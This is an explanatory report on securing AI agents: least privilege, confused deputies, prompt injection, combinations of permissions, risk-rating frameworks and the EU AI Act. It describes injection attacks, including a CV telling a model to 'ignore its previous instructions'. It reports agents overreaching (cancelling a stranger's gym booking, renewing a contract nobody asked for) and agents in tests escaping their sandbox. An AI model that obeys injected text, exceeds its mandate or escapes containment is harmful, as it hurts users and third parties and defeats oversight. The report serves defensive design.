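# Matching an AI agent's privileges to the stakes of its deployment

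## Privileges, autonomy and stakes in AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by acting through other software. Depending on what its owner connects, it can read files, run commands, send messages or spend money. Someone has to decide how much of this a given agent may do, in what environment, and which of its actions a person should see before they take effect. Computer security has dealt with a similar question about ordinary programs since the 1970s. Most of the vocabulary comes from that field, but some of the old answers fit agents poorly.

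A small case from Australia, which ABC News reported on 10 August 2026, illustrates most of the difficulties in matching an agent's privileges to the stakes. A man the reports call Andrew was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work with a person's calendar, email, payment services and websites. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he asked it to book his morning gym classes, and the agent found a way round the gym's limits and reserved places months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The agent tried cancelling the first person's place on the list, the gym's software accepted the request, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to put the stranger back, it said it couldn't.

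The story rests mainly on Andrew's own account and his exchange with the agent. Many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice the next day, but the notice does not independently confirm the story because it took its facts from the ABC report (ASD, 2026). It classes the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user meant. The mechanism is at least mundane, since the booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a place was the person who held it.

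The stakes of booking a gym class were higher here than the task suggested, because a third party lost a place and nobody involved could restore it. A deployment's stakes are the harm it could cause, judged by the data, systems and people the agent can affect and by whether anyone can undo the damage. Andrew had asked for the outcome without saying how to get it. The agent's method was overreach, an action beyond what the user had asked for.

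Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually reject this kind of behaviour. He may well be right, but training can't guarantee it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a model trained never to do something will refrain only with some probability, which shifts with the input and the context. This is why there is interest in limits that hold whatever the model outputs.

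### Tool calls and borrowed credentials

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a host program and giving it tools, which are ordinary software functions such as a file search, a database query or a payment form. The host gives the model a description of each tool. The model then outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in the details. The host runs the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. That one instruction can lead to an email search, several retrievals and a write to the user's disk.

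In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define a tool call as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. They argue that security checks belong at the moment of the call, because only then is it clear which action the agent is about to take, on what and for whom. A broad credential granted at the start authorizes actions before those details are known.

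Many hosts now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to external systems that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A company that wants agents to use its service can publish one MCP server, and any compatible host can then call it. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only fetch information. The MCP specification requires a host to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce this requirement, so the protection depends on whoever builds the host.

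The tools are of little use without access to accounts, and the simplest solution is to let the agent use the user's own. When someone connects an email account, the mail service typically issues a token, a string of characters that stands in for the password, and the host attaches it to every call. A browser agent may not need a token, since it can work in a window where the user has already logged in. Either way, the service receives a request that looks as though it came from the user. The standard case in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a personal agent that can see card numbers and contact details, send emails, make payments and change the calendar. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes that when agents inherit human or system credentials, it becomes hard to tell afterwards who did what.

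A login establishes whose account a request comes from, which is called authentication, but checking whether that account may carry out the action is a separate step called authorisation. The gym's software failed at authorisation, though it may have authenticated the account correctly.

A deployer can limit an agent's privileges and its autonomy. Privilege (or permission) is what the agent is technically able and allowed to read, change or trigger. Autonomy is how far it may decide and act without a person's approval. The two vary independently. An agent that can only read a calendar might run unattended all night, while one that holds a company card might have to wait for approval before each purchase. Removing a privilege rules out a harm, but also any useful work that needed the privilege. Reducing autonomy leaves the harm possible but gives a person the chance to stop it, which helps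 only if that person is paying attention. Either limit might have worked in Andrew's case. A tool that could change only his own bookings would have made the cancellation impossible despite the gym's flaw, and a prompt reading "cancel another member's place?" would probably have stopped him.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard rule for limiting access is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles for protecting information in computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, and that Zhang and colleagues now want builders of agents to adopt. Saltzer and Schroeder gave mainly practical reasons for the rule. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and when somebody misuses a privilege, fewer programs need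 auditing. In their airline example, a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings only for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, a restriction the Australian gym lacked, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list.

Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, not only the first. The argument for checking each tool call developed from this principle. A third, psychological acceptability, concerns the people who have to work with the controls. Zhang and colleagues observe that users tend to refuse or disable protections that burden them too much. This warning applies with some force to software whose main appeal is saving effort.

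Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but it does not by itself ensure that the program uses that authority for the right person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, a nearly true story about a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the output there and the billing information was lost.

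Hardy concluded that the compiler had some authority from the operators and some from the user, but no way to indicate which it was using at a given moment. In security, a program that has legitimate power but is directed by someone with less power is called a confused deputy. Hardy proposed requiring a user who wants output in a certain file to pass the compiler a "capability", a token that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. The user had no such token for the billing file and so could not have passed one on.

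### Prompt injection

An agent with a user's credentials is a deputy of the same kind, and much easier to confuse. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to turn it against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has directed the recruiter's software without having access to it.

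The title's comparison is with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers prevent this with queries that keep the user's input separate from the command, so the database can't execute the input. David C argues that language models have no place for such a barrier, because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Training and special markings can make a model less likely to obey the wrong part but can't rule it out, and he thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be fully solved.

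Designers also can't simply have agents ignore every instruction they come across. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and that a user who asks for a summary may be glad when the agent follows a reference to a related document. Whether an instruction is a helpful adjustment or an attack depends on where it came from and how far it moves the task, and current agents have poor information about where instructions come from. A filter doesn't solve the problem either, because even if it refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for the other 1 per cent.

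David C recommends assuming that an injection will sometimes succeed and asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had the agent's tools directly. He passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Anybody can send an email, so an agent reading the inbox should hold no tool that its owner would refuse to a stranger. The rule is clear, but applying it strictly would limit assistants that read mail and then act on it, which many users want.

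Prompt injection requires an attacker, but no attacker was involved when Andrew's agent overreached in response to an ordinary request. This distinction matters less than one might expect to the person setting permissions, because neither an attacker nor an improvising agent can use a privilege the agent does not have.

### Why the old rule fits agents badly

Even if least privilege covers both dangers, it is harder to apply to agents than it sounds. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why by comparing an agent with a phone app. An Android app usually does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks the permissions it needs from a list, the user sees them, and an outside analyst can inspect the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent's task has no equivalent app or app developer. The user writes a sentence, and the model works out the steps as it goes.

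Their worked example is a browser agent with the task "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work). The least-privilege policy is easy to write. The agent may open issue 745 and type in the comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. However, nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, so it should lose the permission to comment. A system could wipe the agent's memory and work out a new policy, which is safe but discards everything the agent has learned. Or it could revise the policy mid-session, but text from the GitLab page, which an attacker may have written, would still be in the model's input and could influence the revision. Researchers are building systems that derive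 permissions from each task, and those systems have to solve this problem.

Deployers must also decide where to enforce a policy. A browser agent works by clicks and keystrokes, and "may click" is not a meaningful permission, because a click can open a page or delete an account.

Setting a program's privileges was already difficult before agents. Hardy recalled that the conditions under which a program could open a file at Tymshare eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and that every new clause either opened a security hole or broke something legitimate. System architects dealt with this at Tymshare, but with a personal agent the burden falls on the user, who may know nothing about security and whose request may be the only statement of what the agent is supposed to do. Even Andrew, who worked in AI, didn't mention other people's bookings in his request, and he had little reason to.

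### From least privilege to least agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of the main software risks, extended the 1975 rule to address this. It developed its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025) with more than 100 contributors and released it in December 2025, along with the principle of "least agency". TechRepublic explains this principle as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. A deployer applying least privilege would ask whether a support agent needs access to the refund system, and one applying least agency would also ask whether an agent with that access should issue refunds without approval.

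Several entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) show why restricting access alone was too narrow an aim. Some involve leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope, which is a failure of privilege in the older sense of access. In others, agents had proper access to legitimate tools but used them destructively. Other entries describe confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions, so reducing an agent's autonomy by adding a human approver does not guarantee safety either.

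A deployer has three controls over an agent. Permissions determine what the agent can reach. Isolation confines its commands to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems they can affect. Review puts a person or a second model between a proposed action and its execution. None of these gives complete protection. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's own tests left one another messages containing exploits and credentials, and eventually escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The controls also make agents less useful or require engineering work or human attention, so hardly anyone will apply all three at full strength to every agent.

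Limiting an agent to the minimum access its task needs does not determine how strong the controls should be, because some tasks need a great deal of access. Two agents may also need identical permissions even though a mistake by one would lose a few dollars and a mistake by the other would lose someone's medical records. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a gym booking would ordinarily count as one. But the name of a task is a poor guide to its stakes, so the three controls should be scaled to something else.

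## Rating the stakes of a deployment

Each action the agent can take should be rated separately, because a single product can allow actions with very different consequences. One connection to a ticketing system may let an agent search tickets, change records, write to customers and administer the system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, treats these as separate risks.

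The rater lists every action the agent can take and rates each one on how sensitive the data is, how much the action can change, whether anyone can undo the result, how it affects outsiders, and how likely an error or attack is. The worst rating becomes the rating for the whole deployment. The rater then checks whether any actions become more dangerous in combination, as they often do.

The list should record effects as well as tools. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's payment limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The entry "pay approved vendors" doesn't cover this effect, so the list also needs the entry "can bind the company to a contract". OpenAI calls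 the worst item on such a list the maximum completed effect, meaning the most consequential outcome the agent can reach before an independent decision is required.

The list is very long for some agents. An agent that operates a computer through the screen and keyboard can do whatever a person could do there, so the rater has to work from what the logged-in accounts permit.

### Impact and likelihood

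Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a usable set of factors for rating stakes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the original version in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published the current version, 1.5, in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats risk as a function of impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is).

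Five factors affect impact. The first is how much error the field tolerates, since a wrong financial transaction does more harm than a clumsy meeting summary. The second is access to sensitive data, which raises the impact further if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. The third is access to external systems, which the agent could leak data to or overload with requests. The fourth is the scope of the agent's actions. An agent that can only read a database can't damage it, and one with a few fixed tools can do less than one that can operate any interface. The fifth is reversibility. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but it can't unsend an email to a customer, and a sale or contract creates obligations that remain after the mistake.

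IMDA lists several factors that affect the likelihood of harm: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to external systems, reliance on an agent that an outside company provides or runs, and the complexity of the whole system. An agent that follows a written procedure is more predictable than one that plans every step, and an outside company's agent may be hard to inspect.

External systems appear on both lists because data can go out through the connection, which adds to the impact, and hostile text can come in, which adds to the likelihood. A rater who ticks "web access" only once has probably missed one of these effects. IMDA recommends assessing the incoming risk with taint tracing, which means mapping every workflow to see how far untrusted data can travel through the system.

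IMDA's table, which it calls non-exhaustive, has no separate row for people outside the organisation. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list was neither a user of the agent nor a customer of its maker, and might never have learned what happened. Such harm should have its own row because it is easy to overlook when the person harmed has no part in discussing the rating.

It helps to rate impact and likelihood separately and combine them only at the end. A rater can establish most of the impact by reading the agent's permissions. Likelihood has to be forecast, and forecasts for prompt injection are poor because an attacker chooses when and how to try. David C advises assuming that an injection will sometimes succeed. On that assumption, a low estimate of likelihood might justify lighter monitoring, but it shouldn't lead a rater to treat an irreversible payment as low-stakes.

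Agents that look alike can still differ in how likely they are to cause harm. Stability Solutions, a data-integrity company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. Its first outward-facing agent, a chatbot named Howard, only answers questions about the company and its products. Stability nonetheless judged Howard riskier because strangers can talk to it. The internal agents prepare a special dataset for Howard, and employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them.

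### A help desk with three tiers

Another of IMDA's case studies gives an example of a complete rating. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

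About 60 per cent of tickets were rated low in severity and fully reversible. These are password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms or objects. No engineer takes part, though a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems and updates to the chart of accounts, are moderately severe and only partly reversible. For these, the agent diagnoses the fault and writes up a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10 per cent, which are production deployments and changes to security and permissions.

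The scheme's strength is that it rates ticket types, so one agent has three levels of freedom. The third question is a little awkward because the feasibility of review is a property of the control, not the harm, and a dangerous action doesn't become safer when nobody has time to check it.

Some of the ratings also look too low. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission modifications in the highest, but granting an access request normally modifies somebody's permissions. Dayos may mean only routine, pre-approved access by the former, in which case the label needs to be narrower. Password resets are more worrying. An administrator can reverse one by resetting the password again, but if the agent resets it for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help in that case, because the user is the impostor. IMDA reports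 that the change saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licensing costs. It gives no error rate, so the case shows how to build tiers but not how well these ones work.

### The older American model

The US government has scaled security controls to impact for two decades. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, published Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199) in 2004. Under it, an agency gives each type of information three ratings, for the harm if the wrong people see it (confidentiality), if someone improperly alters or destroys it (integrity), and if the people who need it can't get it (availability). A low rating means a limited adverse effect on individuals or on the agency's operations or assets, a moderate rating means a serious effect, and a high rating means a severe or catastrophic one.

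One of the standard's examples is a power plant whose control system holds both sensor readings and routine administrative records. A leak of the sensor readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could be catastrophic, so they rate high for integrity and availability. The administrative records rate low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system takes the higher of the two ratings in each category, so it also rates high for integrity and availability. FIPS 200, a companion standard from 2006, then uses the highest of the three category ratings as the level of the whole system. Security staff call this the high-water mark. It prevents an agency from lowering a system's level by averaging one severe risk with several trivial ones.

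NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards against threats ranging from hostile attacks to human error. NIST also publishes three baselines drawn from the catalogue, for systems rated low, moderate and high. The agency starts with the baseline for its level and tailors it. A team can dispute the rating, but once the rating is settled, the team has much less room to bargain over each safeguard.

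Both the high-water mark and the baselines would suit agents well. The ratings suit them less well because they describe information and the systems that hold it. A mailbox gets the same rating whether the program connected to it can only read or can also act on the outside world. The EU AI Act bases its risk classes on a system's intended purpose instead.

NIST has been working on a version for agents but hasn't finished it. It plans to write this version as an overlay, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as a full set of controls produced by tailoring a baseline. NIST opened the concept paper for comment in August 2025 and proposed separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. On 20 October 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as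 proposed use cases. The only outline posted there covers predictive AI. The October update changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order.

Related work is moving faster. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. None of these is a baseline, so a company that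 wants NIST controls for an agent today has to start from the general catalogue and tailor it itself.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

The high-water mark uses only the worst single rating, so it fails when two or three modest permissions are worse together than any one alone. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described the best-known case, in which an agent can read private data, takes in content an attacker might have written, and can communicate with the outside. Together, these let an attacker steal the data by planting an instruction in the content that tells the agent to read the data and send it out.

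This particular attack fails if the agent lacks private data, exposure to hostile content, or a way to send data out. Without hostile content, nothing misleads the agent into leaking its data. An agent with no private data has nothing to steal, even if it reads hostile web pages and can send requests anywhere. If the agent has no outward channel, hostile content may still fool it, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

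Willison's example of a system that combines all three is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site. The server let an agent read issues, or bug reports, which anyone can file on a public project. It also let the agent open the user's private code repositories and create a pull request, a proposed code change that could expose the private material. Each permission is an ordinary feature of a programming tool, so a rater who assessed them one at a time could miss the risk of combining them.

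People most often miss the outward channel. Willison points out that loading an image from a web address can send stolen text to whoever runs that address, and so can clicking a link. Vendors of affected products have usually responded by closing the channel. Users who combine tools from several makers don't get that protection, because no vendor controls the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. It was partly inspired by Willison and partly by a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes: code may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In Meta's version, an agent may have at most two of the following properties within a session:

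- it processes untrustworthy inputs (A);
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it changes state or communicates externally (C).

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. At a minimum, Meta wants human approval of its actions or another reliable check. The limit applies per session because starting a new session removes the attacker's text from the model's input. Meta also allows an agent to change which of the three it has during a session if the change blocks the attack. For example, it might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

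The words "changes state" make property C broader than Willison's outward channel. A planted instruction to delete files, for example, does damage without sending anything out. Willison welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the pair of A and C as safe. He argued that untrustworthy input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Suppose an agent with no access to private data reads strangers' bug reports on a public project and can also close them. A hostile report could cause it to close every genuine one. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

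One of Meta's hypothetical examples is a coding agent with only properties B and C. It can change production systems with few human interventions, and it complies with the rule because filters keep untrusted text away from it. The filters make prompt injection unlikely, but they don't limit the damage the agent could do by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges. So a rater can use the rule to raise a rating when all three properties are present, but shouldn't lower a rating because one is missing.

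### Permissions spread over several agents

Dividing the permissions among several agents helps if the agents are separate. For example, one agent can read the inbox while another holds the sending tool, so that neither has all three properties. IMDA recommends narrow agents in its advice on OpenClaw. But if the agents can pass each other messages or files, an attacker who reaches one may be able to act through the other.

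Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, sets out a way to look for such combinations before deployment. The method starts by drawing the organisation as a tree. The whole organisation is the root, divisions and departments branch from it, and individual resources such as a database or a queue sit at the tips. To compare two actions on different resources, one finds the smallest unit that contains both resources. If that unit lies at depth D, with the root at 0, the distance between the actions is

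$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where F is a number from 1 to 2 for the more sensitive of the two resources. Parisel calls this distance the blast radius. Take two resources with F at 1.75. If they share a unit at depth 3, they are about 0.014 apart. If they have only the root in common, the figure is 0.875. An agent whose actions span a large distance can cause trouble in parts of the organisation that normally have little to do with each other.

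The analyst then identifies which agents can influence which. One agent influences another if it can write to a resource that the other reads. Agents that message each other directly have influence in both directions, even if this looks like one-way delegation, because the reply may contain an injection. Where such a link exists, Parisel takes the largest distance between the two agents' actions (for a shared resource, between what one can write and what the other can read). If that distance reaches the organisation's threshold, the analyst draws an arrow. An agent's effective autonomy is everything that it or any agent along the arrows may do.

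The last step looks for three patterns among the connected agents:

- An agent that can grant access has influence over the agent that receives it.
- An agent that needs an approval has influence over the agent that gives it.
- An influence path exposes resources in two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart, such as finance and production systems.

Parisel's invented example includes a case of the approval problem, in which a requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue and a deciding agent reads the queue and controls whether the requester gets its release. The requester therefore supplies the evidence for a decision about its own request, so if an attacker controls the requester, the approval provides little protection. A review of individual permissions would miss this problem, because the actions within reach of each agent are at most 0.21875 apart, under the example's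 limit of 0.5 for a single agent.

One could apply Parisel's method to a real deployment, Stability's chatbot Howard, which receives its memory from internal agents. If Howard and those agents talk directly, the method counts the link in both directions, and Howard's effective autonomy could include much of what the internal agents can do. Employees vet the messages, which may well prevent any attack, but the rating should reflect that the deployment's safety depends on this vetting.

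The numbers are less objective than they look because the organisation chooses the tree, the sensitivity labels and the threshold. In the example the threshold is 0.21875, exactly the distance between the requester's actions and the decider's. Raising it to 0.22 would remove the arrow between them and, with it, the warning. The distance depends only on where resources sit, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. Parisel acknowledges this and leaves the severity of operations to future work, along with tests of how precise the warnings are. The analysis can therefore supplement a rating of individual actions but can't replace it. Even without the arithmetic, it is useful to ask where one agent writes something that another reads, and whether any agent supplies the evidence for its own approvals.

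### An email assistant before and after it can send

Suppose a small firm gives its office manager an AI assistant for the company mailbox. The assistant can search, read and summarise messages and save drafts, which the manager sends by hand. A few months later, the firm lets the assistant send replies itself. The table rates both versions on the five factors, and each entry is for the worst action available to that version.

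| Factor | Reads and drafts | Also sends |
|---|---|---|
| Data sensitivity | Moderate: contracts, staff and client details | Moderate: the same mailbox |
| Power to change things | Low: adds drafts | Moderate: makes promises in the firm's name |
| Difficulty of undoing | Low: the manager deletes a bad draft | High: nobody can recall what a stranger has read |
| Effect on outsiders | Low: nothing reaches them without the manager | High: clients may receive fraudulent messages or each other's data |
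| Likelihood of error or attack | Moderate: anyone can email the assistant, but the manager sees its drafts | High: anyone can email it, and nobody checks what it sends |
| Overall | Moderate | High |

In Meta's example of an attack, a spam message tells the assistant to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The drafting assistant might obey as far as it can by preparing a draft to an unknown address, but the manager would have to send it to complete the theft. The second assistant would send the email itself. By adding one permission that most office workers use all day, the firm has raised the maximum completed effect from a bad draft to the theft of the inbox's private contents.

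Under FIPS 199, the rating might not change. If the mailbox already rates moderate for confidentiality, and a false message in the firm's name would do serious but not severe harm, the high-water mark is moderate in both columns. The rating correctly reflects that the information hasn't changed, but it doesn't reflect that a stranger can now extract it. An agent's rating therefore has to include its actions and their combinations as well as its data.

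The moderate rating for the first version depends on two assumptions that somebody should check. One is that information can leave only through drafts. If the assistant's summaries load images or include links, it may already have another outward channel, in which case it belongs in the second column. The other assumption is that the mailbox holds only what the firm thinks it holds. In Willison's sample attack, the attacker asks an assistant to forward password-reset emails and then delete them. A mailbox that receives resets for the firm's bank or payroll accounts also gives access to those accounts, which would justify a high rating for data sensitivity in both versions.

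Meta suggests several ways to remove one of the three properties. The firm could let the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, but trusted senders forward messages from untrusted ones. It could restrict sending to approved recipients, which stops delivery to an attacker's address but not a mix-up in which one client receives another's contract. It could also have the manager approve each message. Any of these limits may justify a rating close to the original moderate, as long as the record shows that the version that can send mail rates high without the limit.

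### Ratings that come out too low

Every rating above involved judgement. IMDA gives factors and illustrations but no formula, so two careful people can disagree about where the moderate rating ends. Teams also have an incentive to rate the stakes too low, because a low rating usually means less work. At the pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, agents with little agency go through a lightweight process, while those with the most agency must be escalated to architecture reviewers and, where appropriate, tested. This uses reviewers' time sensibly, but it also gives a team in a hurry a reason to understate its agent's agency.

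A reviewer can catch much of this by comparing the rating with the agent's actual credentials. If the list shows "read customer records" but the token also permits deletion, the rating has missed a privilege the agent holds. Another warning sign is the same effect listed under two names in two tiers, like the access requests and permission modifications at Dayos. The reviewer can easily test a claim that an action is reversible by asking someone to undo it and report how long that took. Disclosing information can't be undone, even where the system's own state can be restored.

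A rating also goes out of date when the agent gains a new tool, as the email assistant showed. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector write access, and recommends blocking new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them.

Some ratings are low because the team has counted a safeguard, most often human approval. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A very low rejection rate may mean that the agent is good or that people are approving without reading. If a deployment went from high to moderate because of an approval step, and the approver accepts nearly everything within a couple of seconds, whoever reviews the rating should put it back to high until there is better evidence. This is easier if the team recorded the rating twice, once without safeguards and once with them. IMDA calls the second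 figure residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

A second person can also rate the same list without seeing the first rating. If the two ratings differ by a whole level, the raters have usually imagined different worst cases, and the team should write down the worse one. If the agent's logs later contain an action that isn't on the list, the team has to add it and rate the deployment again.

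## What the EU AI Act requires at each level of risk

In the European Union, a deployer's legal duties depend largely on the AI Act, not on the deployer's own rating of the stakes. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and, unlike Singapore's voluntary framework, is binding. It sorts AI systems into classes by risk, and an agent's class can differ widely from the rating its permissions would suggest.

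Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full text of the Act as it has stood since July 2026. The Act defines risk much as IMDA does, by probability and severity. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system (or has someone else develop it) and supplies it under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so Andrew would have had no deployer's duties over his gym bookings even if he had lived in the EU.

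The word "agent" has no legal meaning in the Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the legislature chose this deliberately, because it wanted a definition it wouldn't have to rewrite whenever the technology changed. An agent still counts as an AI system, because that category covers any machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings.

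### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't make a banned practice lawful. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's AI Office considers the bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities "particularly relevant" to agents.

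High-risk systems are legal, but providers must meet many requirements before selling them. The next level down covers systems with transparency duties. Article 50 requires that people know when they are interacting with AI and that AI-generated content carry a mark software can detect. The lowest level, which covers most AI systems, has no specific duties.

Even the transparency duties depend partly on an agent's permissions. Nannini and colleagues argue that these duties apply to anyone the agent's actions reach, not just its user, so they would cover the recipient of an email. On that reading, the office manager's assistant in the earlier example would have to identify itself as an AI to clients if the firm let it send messages on its own.

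### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system becomes high-risk either through the products listed in Annex I of the Act or through the uses listed in Annex III.

The Annex I route covers a system that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It applies only if the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. An agent that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes can qualify because EU law may treat it as a medical device. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. An agent that adjusts a ventilator's alarm limits would probably meet this definition, but one that files the manufacturer's invoices would not. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route for machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved the machinery regulation to a part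 of Annex I where very little of the AI Act applies directly, so machinery law now sets most of the rules for AI built into a factory machine.

Of the two routes to high-risk status, Annex III is more likely to apply to an office agent. It names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The annex covers only the uses it lists within each area, such as selecting job applicants or scoring an individual's credit, so working in one of these areas doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

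Under this route, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider must assess this before putting the system on the market, when it may not yet know which databases or accounts a customer will connect. The system's access therefore has little effect on its classification.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. A provider can rely on it if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares material for somebody else's assessment or improves work a person has already finished. The exception is never available for a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability, as a CV-screening agent usually does.

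### The draft guidelines of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these rules in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively. Three of their positions matter particularly for agents.

Adding a human approver doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider may still cite a person's role as evidence that the agent's task is merely preparatory. This resembles the practice of rating a deployment first without its safeguards and then with them, except that the law doesn't allow the second, lower rating.

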